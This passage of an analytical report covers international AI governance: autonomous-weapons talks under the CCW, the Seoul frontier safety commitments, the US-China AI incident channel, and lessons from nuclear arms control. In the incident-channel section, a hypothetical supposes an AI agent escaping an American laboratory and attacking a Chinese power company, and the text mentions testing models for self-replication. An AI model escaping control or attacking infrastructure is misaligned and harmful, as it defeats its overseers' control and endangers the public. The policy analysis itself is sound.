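The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which governments adopted in 1980 to restrict weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians. The convention is a framework with five protocols, each containing the rules for one category of weapon, such as blinding lasers (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). A treaty on autonomous weapons would be a sixth protocol.

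The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so in practice one objection is enough to stop a text. A government can object to the agenda, the mandate for negotiations, any phrase in a draft, or the finished protocol. Supporters of a treaty have to avoid an objection at every stage, so they tend to weaken the text until the least willing government can accept it.

The rule has an advantage. A protocol that survived all this would have the consent of Russia, the United States, China, India and Israel, the countries whose weapons cause most of the concern. But this rarely happens. The CCW has not passed a new law regulating weapons in 30 years, according to the Guardian report that Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) summarises. (Its most recent protocol, from 2003, is about clearing up explosives left behind after a war.)

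In 2023 the parties told an expert group of government representatives to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". This let governments work on the same text without settling their main disagreement, which was whether to have a treaty. From 2024 the Netherlands, which chaired the group, kept revising a "rolling text" between sessions.

Support for this text grew quickly. In September 2025, 42 countries said in a joint statement that the rolling text was a sufficient basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). A year later, more than 70 countries held that view. In September 2026, all 128 parties accepted a version of the text, as Citizen Digital's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* reported. Campaigners accused the United States, Russia and their allies of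 trying to weaken it.

### What the Assembly votes show

The General Assembly decides by majority, so its votes on autonomous weapons show how many countries want to act when no country has a veto. The 2023 figures come from CADE's *UN General Assembly adopts resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, the 2024 figures from the United Nations' *Threat of Mass-Destruction Weapons in Space, New Technology in Military Domain*, and the 2025 figures from the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

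| Vote | For | Against | Abstained | States that voted against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | Belarus, India, Mali, Russia |
| December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

On 29 October 2026, 163 countries voted for that year's resolution on autonomous weapons in the first vote, held in committee, according to Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. The previous year's resolution had received 156 votes at the same stage (Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025)).

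These majorities are easy to overrate because none of the first three resolutions started treaty negotiations. The first asked the UN Secretary-General to collect governments' views and write a report, and the second created a forum for discussion. The third called on the CCW's parties to finish the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". About 100 countries support legally binding rules, according to *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. That is most of the CCW's membership, but many fewer than 164.

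Several important countries also changed position. The United States voted for the first resolution (Arab News, *U.N. General Assembly adopts 1st resolution on autonomous weapons*, 2023) but against the third. India opposed the first, abstained on the second, and did neither on the third. China abstained on all three.

Anderson and Waxman's forecast looks good so far. Most countries favor limits on autonomous weapons, but several that are likely to use them are opposed. The division is less neat than Anderson and Waxman expected, however. France, Germany and Italy, all major arms producers, joined a coalition of 50 states that asked for a strict negotiating mandate in October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026). Anderson and Waxman gave no deadline, so their claim still stands, and it has more evidence behind it than most claims of its kind.

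### The review conference of November 2026

The parties met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what should follow the expert group. They had two main proposals. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year. Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador who was to chair one of the conference's committees, proposed 15 days in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028.

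Russia disrupted the opening day with a dispute over observers' rights, as Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported. A clear majority still backed Schialer's timetable early in the week, according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). Løvold works for Lex International, a Geneva group that wants a treaty, so his judgements are partisan, but his account of how the wording changed is the most detailed.

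| Time | Proposed wording |
|---|---|
| Start of the week | Negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
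| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

Delegates told Løvold that the head of the Russian delegation said he had no instructions from Moscow to agree to any "negotiations". Nobody seemed to know what a "framework protocol" was, since the CCW is already a framework with protocols.

The conference ended before dawn on 21 November. The parties agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but made no commitment to binding rules, according to the Associated Press report *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that the glass might be half empty. Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, complained that states would go on talking for a fourteenth year. Deen (2026) gave the pessimistic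 view in his headline, *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*.

"Dead end" goes too far. A diplomat who attended told Reuters that the military powers had put up many obstacles, but that a protocol "remains a possibility, and with a short-term mandate". The change from "negotiate" to "elaborate" also matters less than the campaigners suggest, because Russia could have refused to adopt the finished protocol in 2028 even under the strongest mandate. But a mandate to negotiate a protocol would have settled that the result should be binding, and the pro-treaty governments will now have to argue about that as well.

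It isn't clear how much of the failure was Russia's doing. Reuters said Russian opposition had weakened the outcome, while Løvold blames the United States too, for whittling down the text beforehand. The United States also opposes binding rules. If Russia had given way that night, the American delegation might have objected instead, or it might have been unwilling to object alone.

### The missed deadline

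On 5 October 2023, António Guterres and Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, urged governments to start negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons and to finish by 2026, Computer Weekly reported. Stop Killer Robots quoted Guterres at the time as calling on states "to conclude by 2026 a legally binding instrument". The Associated Press misstated this deadline in November 2026, when it wrote that he had set 2026 as the deadline for *launching* negotiations.

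Governments have missed both versions of the deadline. They had not begun formal negotiations by early December 2026, and their new mandate runs to 2028. If the joint call implied that a treaty by 2026 was feasible, the record so far contradicts that claim, with only a few weeks of the year left.

Guterres and Spoljaric might fairly answer that they were making an appeal, and that people set ambitious deadlines to make others hurry. The deadline may have helped. Support for negotiations on the rolling text rose from 42 countries to more than 70 in the last year before the deadline. But anyone who used the date to plan, such as a campaign group deciding how long to fund its work in Geneva, would have been badly misled. By the end of 2023, they could already see that the CCW needed Russia's consent and that Russia had voted in December against even requesting a report.

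This failure is also stronger evidence of infeasibility than most missed deadlines, because governments did try. About 100 of them wanted binding rules, had a text to work from, and argued through the night for a mandate, but the consensus rule stopped them. A protocol is infeasible within the CCW as long as one party refuses it, but Russia could change its position, and the other countries could negotiate in another forum.

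### Negotiating without the military powers

States that want a treaty can negotiate one outside the CCW. They could hold their own conference, as the supporters of the landmine treaty did in the 1990s, or ask the General Assembly to open negotiations, by majority vote. Several campaign groups called for such a process during the November conference. Løvold concluded afterwards that states serious about protections against AI weapons "will now have to pursue them elsewhere".

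The main argument for leaving the CCW is that the most reluctant government could no longer use its veto to set the terms, so the treaty could include the prohibitions that were dropped at 3:30 a.m. Supporters also hope that a clear ban would stigmatize the weapons and so influence even countries that never sign. They think waiting is harmful too. Løvold said the draft mandate looked "designed to keep talks trapped" for years in a process that does not work, while armies get used to the weapons and become harder to persuade.

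The case against is that the treaty would bind the wrong countries, since Russia, the United States and Israel would almost certainly stay out. The UN treaty banning nuclear weapons had 74 parties by October 2025, none of them nuclear-armed. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons would refute the claim that no ban could ever be agreed, but it would not refute Anderson and Waxman's forecast, and it would make Ackerman's doubts more pressing.

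Some likely signatories might also hesitate. Ukraine, Poland, Romania and the three Baltic states abstained when the General Assembly voted in 2024, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations*. Poland abstained again in 2025. All six countries have reason to fear Russia, and they might not want to give up weapons that Russia could keep.

The figure of 100 supporters is therefore a poor guide to how many countries would join a separate treaty. The 42 governments that endorsed the rolling text in 2025 said they were ready to negotiate "within the CCW". Brazil, which delivered that statement and was one of the seven countries pushing for a protocol, argued for compromise on the last day of the conference. Its ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that leaving with no deal would be terrible for the world and for the United Nations. A government that reasons like this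 will probably want to see what the new mandate produces before it leaves the CCW talks.

The campaigners' claim that binding rules can't come from the CCW has held up so far, but it will be proved wrong if the parties adopt a binding protocol by 2028. If Russia or another party blocks one, the governments that stayed in the CCW talks will have lost two more years, though they will find it easier to persuade countries like Brazil to negotiate elsewhere.

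## Did the agreements change what governments and companies do?

Sceptics who wrongly predicted that an agreement would not be signed often reply that it will have no effect. That is a separate claim, to be judged by what the parties do after signing.

An agreement can lead a party to do something it would not otherwise have done, such as publish a safety plan. It can also change what others expect of a party and how they plan, even if that party's behaviour stays the same. And it can leave a text that legislators or later negotiators cite, even if nothing else happens for years. Critics who call an agreement empty usually mean that no action followed.

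### What companies promised in Seoul

The easiest agreement to check is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made. The British and South Korean governments announced on 21 May 2024, during the Seoul summit, that 16 organisations had agreed to them. The signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, and one Chinese company, Zhipu. The full text is in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, under the title *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

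Each company promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. In it, the company had to explain how it would assess its models, set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and say what it would do if a model reached one. "In the extreme", the companies would not develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep the risk below the threshold. These commitments were much more specific than anything ministers accepted for their own governments at the summit where the companies made them. But they were voluntary, and companies could change their approach as long as they explained why in public.

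The British government added more companies to its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, counted 20 signatories. Eight of them, including all three Chinese signatories, had not published a framework.

At most 12 of the 20 therefore met the deadline, and that count includes xAI, which had only a draft ready for Paris.

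Three of the 12 companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, already had frameworks before they made the promise at the Seoul summit. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) notes that OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. The other nine published theirs after the summit. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all did so in the first ten days of February 2025, which is hard to explain without the deadline. These publications contradict the claim that the companies would do nothing.

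### What the frameworks commit companies to

A company can publish a framework that commits it to very little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the French non-profit SaferAI, scored all 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent, with Anthropic highest at 34 per cent and Cohere lowest at 8 per cent.

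AI is a young field, so low scores against the nuclear industry's standards are not surprising. It is fairer to compare companies with what other AI companies had already accepted. A company that matched its best-scoring peer on each criterion would have scored 54 per cent, three times the median.

The detailed scores are worse than the totals suggest. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many thresholds relied on words like "severe" that nobody can measure. Companies said they "may consider" pausing development, or would do so "as appropriate", and often didn't say who would decide. Several judged risk relative to what competitors were doing, so one company's lower standards could give the others a reason to lower theirs. Some companies also weakened their frameworks without clear justification, although the Seoul text required them to give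 reasons for changes. The companies that published a framework kept that part of the promise, but many of the frameworks contained much less than they were supposed to.

Stelling and colleagues scored companies' documents, but a company may do more or less than it writes down. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI both added safeguards to new models because, under their own frameworks, they could not rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon. The companies did change what they do, but the Seoul summit deserves little credit because both had frameworks before it.

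The frameworks have had a clearer effect on the law. The European Union's AI Act imposes obligations on developers of the most capable models, and they can show that they comply by following a code of practice that requires such a framework. A California law in force since January 2026 requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York passed a similar law in December 2025. Legislators might have had the idea without the Seoul summit, but by then they had a dozen published frameworks to work from. The California law also gives outsiders firmer grounds to expect companies to keep their commitments, although it remains unclear what counts as a violation. The law may also lead companies to keep their frameworks vague, because they can be fined for breaking them.

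Despite the Chinese signatories' silence, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, made separate safety commitments in December 2024, according to Zhang and colleagues. The companies pledged to assess models before release and keep testing them afterwards. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a model framework with "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" for unacceptable risk. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability but did not publish the results. Foreign governments therefore cannot easily tell how much the Chinese commitments have changed what companies do. Five of the eight companies that had not published a framework were not Chinese, so nationality alone doesn't explain the failure to publish.

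### After the Lima statement

The Lima statement of November 2024 is harder to test. Neither government was known to be planning to let AI decide on nuclear use, so a promise not to do so may produce no observable change.

American law changed soon after Lima. In December 2024 Congress declared in its annual defence act that the use of AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires positive human action. But members of Congress had already proposed legislation on the subject in April 2023, and Biden had issued his own memorandum on AI and launch protocols the month before Lima.

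The best evidence of a change in China would be a doctrine or law that repeats the Lima commitment. But China abstained in December 2025 when the UN General Assembly urged nuclear powers to publish such doctrines, and the September 2026 summit statements on AI did not repeat the sentence from Lima.

There is also no good evidence that the statement changed expectations. Jake Sullivan had seen no imminent risk beforehand, so he had little reason to change his expectations.

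The Lima text has had some use. In its 2025 resolution, the General Assembly listed China among the countries that had made statements on human control, presumably because of Lima. Future negotiators can cite this as a precedent, and a Chinese official who wanted to reject the principle altogether would have to explain what had changed.

The Shenzhen meeting in November 2026 could be a second step, since Scott Bessent said the presidents had extended the idea to military decisions in general. He told CNBC that competition over AI would not affect this understanding, according to AsiaOne. Trump was vaguer. He told NBC that both countries thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that "we didn't get into the definition", as BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported. Without definitions, no one can tell whether an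 army is complying. More than a week after Trump's interview, neither government had explained how the military understanding would work, as Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

### How would the incident channel work?

The alert channel announced in September 2026, which one headline described as "Nuclear-Hotline-Style", should be easier to judge, because people can check whether it exists. It was still a plan seven weeks later, when Bessent included it in his 10 November speech among the things the two sides "expect" to do, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) pointed out that he gave no start date and did not say how either side would handle an alert.

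Neither government has published contact points, a reporting deadline, or rules on what to report. The White House fact sheet does not define what would count as an incident, according to Stan. No public report shows that anyone has tested or used the channel.

These details are not hard to write. Other authorities have already done it for the companies they regulate, as Zhang and colleagues describe.

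| Who must be told | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office, under the code of practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU AI Office, under the code of practice | A serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| California's government | Imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours |
| New York's government | A safety incident | 72 hours |
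| The other government, under the US-China channel | Not published | Not published |

If an AI agent escaped from an American laboratory and attacked a Chinese power company, most people would say that Washington should call Beijing. The right response is less clear if engineers stopped the agent before it reached anyone else's systems, or if Washington learned of the escape only by spying on a Chinese laboratory. The two governments need to settle such cases beforehand, because officials in a crisis will be tempted to interpret any gap in their own favour.

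It is unclear whether the September agreements have produced any action yet. A spokesman for China's commerce ministry said the New York trade talks included the "first dialogue" on AI under the two countries' economic consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). But those talks took place before the governments announced the agreements. The claim that the channel is empty still stands, though the channel is only ten weeks old.

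### When Beijing did not answer

The United States and China have had other crisis lines, and their main weakness has been that Chinese officials do not always pick up.

The United States and China set up a direct line between their presidents in 1998. In May 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during NATO's war over Kosovo, and President Jiang Zemin did not take President Clinton's call for a week. In April 2001, after an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan, the American ambassador spent hours trying to reach Chinese officials who would not return his calls. The two defence ministries added their own line in 2008. When an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin immediately asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, and Beijing refused. China's defence ministry said the United States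 had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

Kurt Campbell, Biden's senior adviser on Asia, said in 2021 that the hotline had rung for hours in an empty room the couple of times the Americans used it.

The equipment worked in these cases. American officials often say the Chinese side stayed silent because its officers can't speak until the Communist Party's leaders have agreed on a position. Chinese analysts object that a hotline makes it safer for American ships and aircraft to operate close to China, which Beijing wants to discourage. If either explanation is right, an AI channel could have the same problem.

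Some calls have been answered. General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, spoke to his Chinese counterpart in October 2020 and January 2021 to assure him that the United States was not about to attack. Beijing suspended several military contacts in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, but the two countries resumed them after the Woodside summit in 2023. Unanswered calls get more attention than routine ones, so the famous cases probably make the lines seem less reliable than they are.

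Washington and Beijing might find an AI incident easier to discuss than a collision or a balloon. If criminals or an uncontrolled agent were responsible, neither government would have to defend its armed forces, and both would want to limit the damage. But the government making the call might have to admit that one of its companies had lost control of a model. The EU's code of practice addresses a similar problem by stating that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. The two governments could adopt the same principle. It would help less if one suspected the other of a deliberate attack, which is also when Beijing has been least willing to talk.

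### Can talks become a trap?

Some critics worry instead that the agreements will matter too much. *AI Dialogue with China*, from the free-market Washington think tank R Street, welcomes talks and even crisis channels, but warns that talks can drift into binding limits that hold back the honest party and help the one that cheats.

R Street thinks AI agreements would face problems similar to those of two earlier arms treaties. In 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their battleships. Japan withdrew in 1934 and built freely, after the others had spent years planning their navies around the limits. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 while secretly building a huge bioweapons programme. R Street argues that AI has no equivalent of a battleship's tonnage to measure, and that a research programme that obeys an AI treaty looks the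 same as one that breaks it.

These examples are good evidence that a binding limit is risky when cheating is hard to detect, but they don't show that informal dialogue drifts into a treaty against the participants' wishes. Governments went to the Washington conference to limit navies, and the negotiators of the 1972 convention set out to ban a class of weapons. The AI talks between the United States and China have not drifted toward a treaty either. Since the Geneva meeting in 2024, neither government has accepted a limit on its AI development, and Bessent's November speech contained no commitment to slow down, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

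The Seoul commitments are a better example of drift, though R Street does not mention them. Within two years of companies' voluntary promise to publish safety frameworks, lawmakers in the EU, California and New York had made frameworks a legal requirement, while the Chinese signatories had published nothing. But the EU's law also applies to Chinese companies that sell their models in Europe, and Beijing requires its own companies to register many public AI services and pass a security assessment before release. Those assessments mostly cover content and ordinary security, not catastrophic risks.

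*Cooperate or Compete?* (Force Distance Times, 2024), by Emily de la Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic, applied this worry to China. It predicted that Beijing would offer cooperation on AI safety in exchange for American technology, sign agreements that made the United States less competitive, and then break them. It cited a 2006 nuclear power deal, after which entities tied to the Chinese government stole designs from the American company Westinghouse, and China's failure to enforce UN sanctions on North Korea that it had voted for. In line with this prediction, Chinese officials asked for chips in Geneva, but Washington refused. The prediction that China would break an agreement has not been tested, because no agreement yet sets limits on it.

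The argument for talking is that governments need contacts and technical knowledge before they can agree on anything difficult. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) make a version of this argument in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*. China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, who has an obvious interest in promoting cooperation, said in November that it might not resolve every challenge but that "none can be resolved without it".

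The evidence for this view is more relevant than the battleship example, but there is less of it. The Lima statement came six months after the Geneva talks, and both sides learned from Geneva's failures to agree on an agenda first. But nobody knows whether Lima would have happened without Geneva. The contacts made in Geneva also may not have lasted, because the State Department and China's foreign ministry were prominent there, whereas trade officials ran the 2026 talks under a different US president.

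R Street also complains that Beijing sent diplomats instead of engineers to the earlier talks, and that Washington has now put the Treasury Department in charge. If this is a problem, it is a bigger one for people who value the talks as a way to build expertise. Bessent's plan for the two countries to exchange methods of testing models before release would strengthen their case, if the people who do the testing attend.

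## How have claims of impossibility fared in arms control?

People on both sides of the argument over AI talks cite arms control, where governments have negotiated over dangerous technology for generations. Experienced officials and journalists have often said that the next agreement could not be reached, and enough time has passed to see which of them were right.

The cases below are famous and were chosen because they ended in different ways, so they cannot show how often pessimists are right. They are better evidence of how some obstacles that looked permanent were overcome and why others were not.

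### The missiles Moscow would not scrap

In the 1970s the Soviet Union aimed hundreds of intermediate-range nuclear missiles at Western Europe, including the new mobile SS-20. NATO decided in 1979 to deploy 572 American missiles in response and to negotiate at the same time. On 18 November 1981 President Ronald Reagan offered to cancel the deployment if the Soviet Union scrapped all its intermediate-range missiles, a proposal that became known as the zero option.

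Few of the people involved expected Moscow to accept. An American memorandum from the month before, *National Security Planning Group Meeting* (1981), proposed opening the talks this way but noted that their context "could hardly be less favorable". Alexander Haig, Reagan's secretary of state, objected that the idea was "not negotiable" and would look like propaganda, according to History News Network. Richard Perle, the Pentagon official who championed it, did not mind, because he was in no hurry to limit American missiles. His boss, Caspar Weinberger, at first feared that the Soviets would accept. But the Soviet news agency Tass dismissed the offer within a day as a propaganda ploy (NZPA-Reuter's *Soviets pour scorn on Reagan call*).

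In early 1983 Talbott called the zero option "simply nonnegotiable" in *Playing Nuclear Poker*, an article for Time magazine. He had good reasons. The Kremlin had spent billions of roubles on the SS-20, and Soviet generals hated dismantling even antique weapons. Moscow would also be trading real missiles for "paper" ones, which the United States had not deployed and might never manage to, given the turmoil in Western Europe. Yuri Andropov, the new Soviet leader, had already said "We are not naive people" when he rejected the offer.

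A compromise that looked more realistic had failed by then. In the summer of 1982, Paul Nitze, the chief American negotiator, secretly worked out a plan with his Soviet counterpart, Yuli Kvitsinsky. Time reported that Nitze would have given up one of the two planned types of American missile altogether. Both governments rejected the plan.

On 8 December 1987 Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which abolished all US and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles. The Soviet Union gave up its SS-20s in Asia as well as in Europe, as the most demanding version of the zero option required.

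Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Reagan's Zero Option* attributes the Soviet reversal to the American missiles that began to arrive in Europe in late 1983, after which "the Soviets folded". But the Soviets first walked out of the talks and stayed away for more than a year. In ADST's oral history *Paul Nitze and a Walk in the Woods* (2016), an American diplomat dates the change to Gorbachev's arrival in power, in March 1985. Both explanations are probably needed. The deployment gave Washington real missiles to trade for Soviet ones, and Gorbachev wanted the deal enough to scrap far more missiles than the Americans did.

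Talbott's claim was right when he made it, but events later overtook it. He was describing a particular trade in talks then under way, and Moscow never accepted that trade, because by 1987 the American missiles had already been deployed. Anyone who remembered only the word "nonnegotiable" would have been wrong within five years.

Some proposals dismissed as propaganda do turn out to be infeasible. In January 1986 Gorbachev proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by the end of the century. According to Gorbachev's spokesman, whom the National Security Archive cites, the Soviet drafters saw almost no chance that the United States would accept the plan and valued it as propaganda. The American drafters of the zero option had viewed their own proposal in much the same way. The United States did not accept the abolition plan, as its drafters had expected.

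### Inspectors on Soviet soil

The same treaty ended a much older Soviet refusal to admit foreign inspectors. Stalin had opposed inspections for political reasons and because they could show an enemy where to strike. In 1955 Nikita Khrushchev dismissed an American offer of mutual surveillance flights as spying. In the nuclear test ban talks of the early 1960s, Moscow offered two or three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. The diplomat in ADST's oral history recalls that when the Reagan administration demanded on-site inspection for missiles, people thought that "unattainable" too. This recollection dates from after the event, so the claim can't be scored, but four decades of Soviet refusals made the view sensible.

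In September 1986, at a 35-nation conference in Stockholm, the Soviet Union accepted short-notice inspections of military exercises on its territory. The INF Treaty went further. American inspectors visited Soviet missile bases and monitored the gates of a missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years. When Moscow said in 1987 that it would accept inspections almost anywhere, American agencies and companies worried about Soviet inspectors in their plants, and the United States scaled back its demand for inspections.

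This became possible because Gorbachev was less attached to secrecy than earlier Soviet leaders, not because of any invention. But technology had already made inspectors less necessary. Maurer (2018) describes how supporters of arms control in the 1940s had to find a way to watch the entire earth for nuclear tests, which some thought only a world government could do. Solving that problem took new technologies combined with new organisations and ideas. By 1972 the two countries could count missile silos by satellite well enough to sign their first limits on long-range missiles without inspectors.

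Two pessimistic claims failed for different reasons. Reconnaissance satellites disproved the claim that arms limits could not be verified without inspectors, and Gorbachev disproved the claim that Moscow would never admit inspectors when he agreed to let them in. The Soviet refusal was always a political choice that could be reversed, but it lasted 40 years, far longer than any useful forecast covers.

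### Kennedy's 15 to 25 nuclear powers

At a press conference on 21 March 1963, President John F. Kennedy said he could imagine a president in the 1970s facing a world with 15 to 25 nuclear powers. By the end of the 1970s there were six or seven, depending on whether one counts India, which tested a device in 1974. There are nine today.

Kennedy was arguing for a test ban, and he gave the number as a possibility if governments failed to act, not as a claim that agreement was impossible. Governments did act, at least in part, so nobody can say whether the forecast was wrong, though people often cite it as the classic false alarm. Many of Kennedy's contemporaries did believe that no agreement or incentive would stop the spread of the bomb. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence secretary, wrote in 1960 that no country had yet "resisted the temptation" once it had the physical ability.

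*Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf, 2009) reviewed six decades of such forecasts by American intelligence agencies and independent experts. It found that the forecasts were far too pessimistic overall, and that the independent experts did worse than the intelligence agencies. A month before Kennedy spoke, his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had named eight countries that might build nuclear weapons within ten years. China, Israel, India and South Africa eventually did, though South Africa later dismantled its bombs. Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany never built any.

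According to Yusuf, forecasters' main error was to treat the spread of the bomb as a question of technology. In 1960 the National Planning Association, an American research group, used measures of industrial capacity to list 12 countries that could make a few plutonium weapons within five years. The list included Belgium, Canada, Italy and Switzerland, which probably could have built the bomb but didn't want it enough. American security guarantees gave several of them less reason to want it.

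Single events also swayed the experts. In 1962 Leonard Beaton and a co-author argued that the right incentives could keep capable countries from going nuclear. China tested a bomb in 1964, and two years later Beaton suggested there might be 32 potential nuclear states by 1995. In *Oracles of Proliferation*, Pelopidas (2011) blames a shared "proliferation paradigm", a view of history that limits which futures experts can imagine.

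Forecasters also underestimated the spread of nuclear weapons. In August 1949, five days before the first Soviet nuclear test, an American intelligence report still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date. Almost no one expected India's 1998 tests. The optimists of 1962 praised four countries for choosing not to build nuclear weapons, but two of them, India and Israel, later built them.

It is hard to know how much the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 contributed to the low number of nuclear-armed states. American guarantees, threats and the expense of a bomb programme also discouraged proliferation. Warnings like Kennedy's may have helped to prevent what they described, which would make the forecasters look worse than they were.

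### A landmine ban in 14 months

In May 1996 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which works by consensus and now hosts the talks on autonomous weapons, agreed only to tighten their rules on landmines. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised a conference in Ottawa by inviting governments to return and sign a total ban on anti-personnel mines by the end of 1997. Many diplomats thought this reckless, but 122 countries signed the ban on 3 and 4 December 1997.

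This case is the weakest evidence about pessimists, because much of what we know about their scepticism comes from campaigners and Canadian officials who described it after they had won. It is much clearer how the sponsors got the treaty. They left the forum that required consensus, invited only governments that accepted the goal, and adopted rules that allowed a vote. When the United States asked for exceptions, including one for Korea, the other governments refused and went ahead without the United States.

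Anyone who said in 1996 that the major military powers would not accept a ban on anti-personnel landmines was right. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan never joined. The countries that did join gave up a weapon that many of their generals did not need. A 1996 study for the Red Cross, written by a former military officer, concluded that the mines were of limited use in battle.

Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia or its ally Belarus, revised that judgement as the threat from Russia grew. In 2025 they gave notice that they were leaving the treaty.

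### Why the Baruch Plan failed

In March 1946, seven months after Hiroshima, a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed that a United Nations authority own the world's uranium and run every dangerous nuclear activity. The United States would hand over its bombs at the end of the process. Bernard Baruch, the financier President Harry Truman chose to present the plan, made it tougher. He wanted to abolish the UN Security Council veto on atomic matters, punish violators swiftly, and begin with a survey of Soviet resources.

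The Soviet Union replied within days by proposing the reverse order, in which governments would ban the bomb first and then destroy existing weapons within three months. In December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission voted ten to none for the American plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, find that the idea of putting nuclear weapons under international control went remarkably far, but that an agreement was never close. The United States, the only country with the bomb, made giving it up official policy, and Stalin agreed to set up the UN Atomic Energy Commission. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that any of several factors would have been enough to cause it. By the middle of 1946 the Americans had lost whatever hope they had of an agreement, and both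 sides were negotiating for propaganda. Stalin had committed himself to building his own bomb, and most American officials expected to stay ahead in any arms race.

Two of the obstacles would have been serious even between friendlier governments. The first was the order of the steps. Any sequence would have left one country exposed for a while, and under Baruch's, the Soviet Union would have revealed its secrets while the United States kept making bombs. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, compared this to asking the Russians to show their only two cards before the Americans decided whether to keep playing. The second was that inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States would also have shown it which Soviet sites to bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any monitoring scheme that would have satisfied both countries.

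General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, was one of the pessimists. He thought the United States could give up the bomb only after there was an enforceable ban on war, which he did not expect. He was right to doubt that there would be an agreement, but partly for bad reasons. In 1948 he wrote that Soviet industry was to American industry what an oxcart is to an automobile, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb the following year.

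*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of how writers on AI use nuclear history, notes that they tend to draw cautionary lessons from these events. Zaidi and Dafoe are more careful about the comparison, warning that this is a single case and that private companies, not governments, develop most AI. The plan's failure didn't rule out weaker agreements. In 1957 governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency, which *You need to know about the Baruch Plan* describes as "much weaker" than the authority proposed in 1946. The agency owns no mines, but it inspects civilian nuclear plants in most of the world.

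### Two treaties that are still missing

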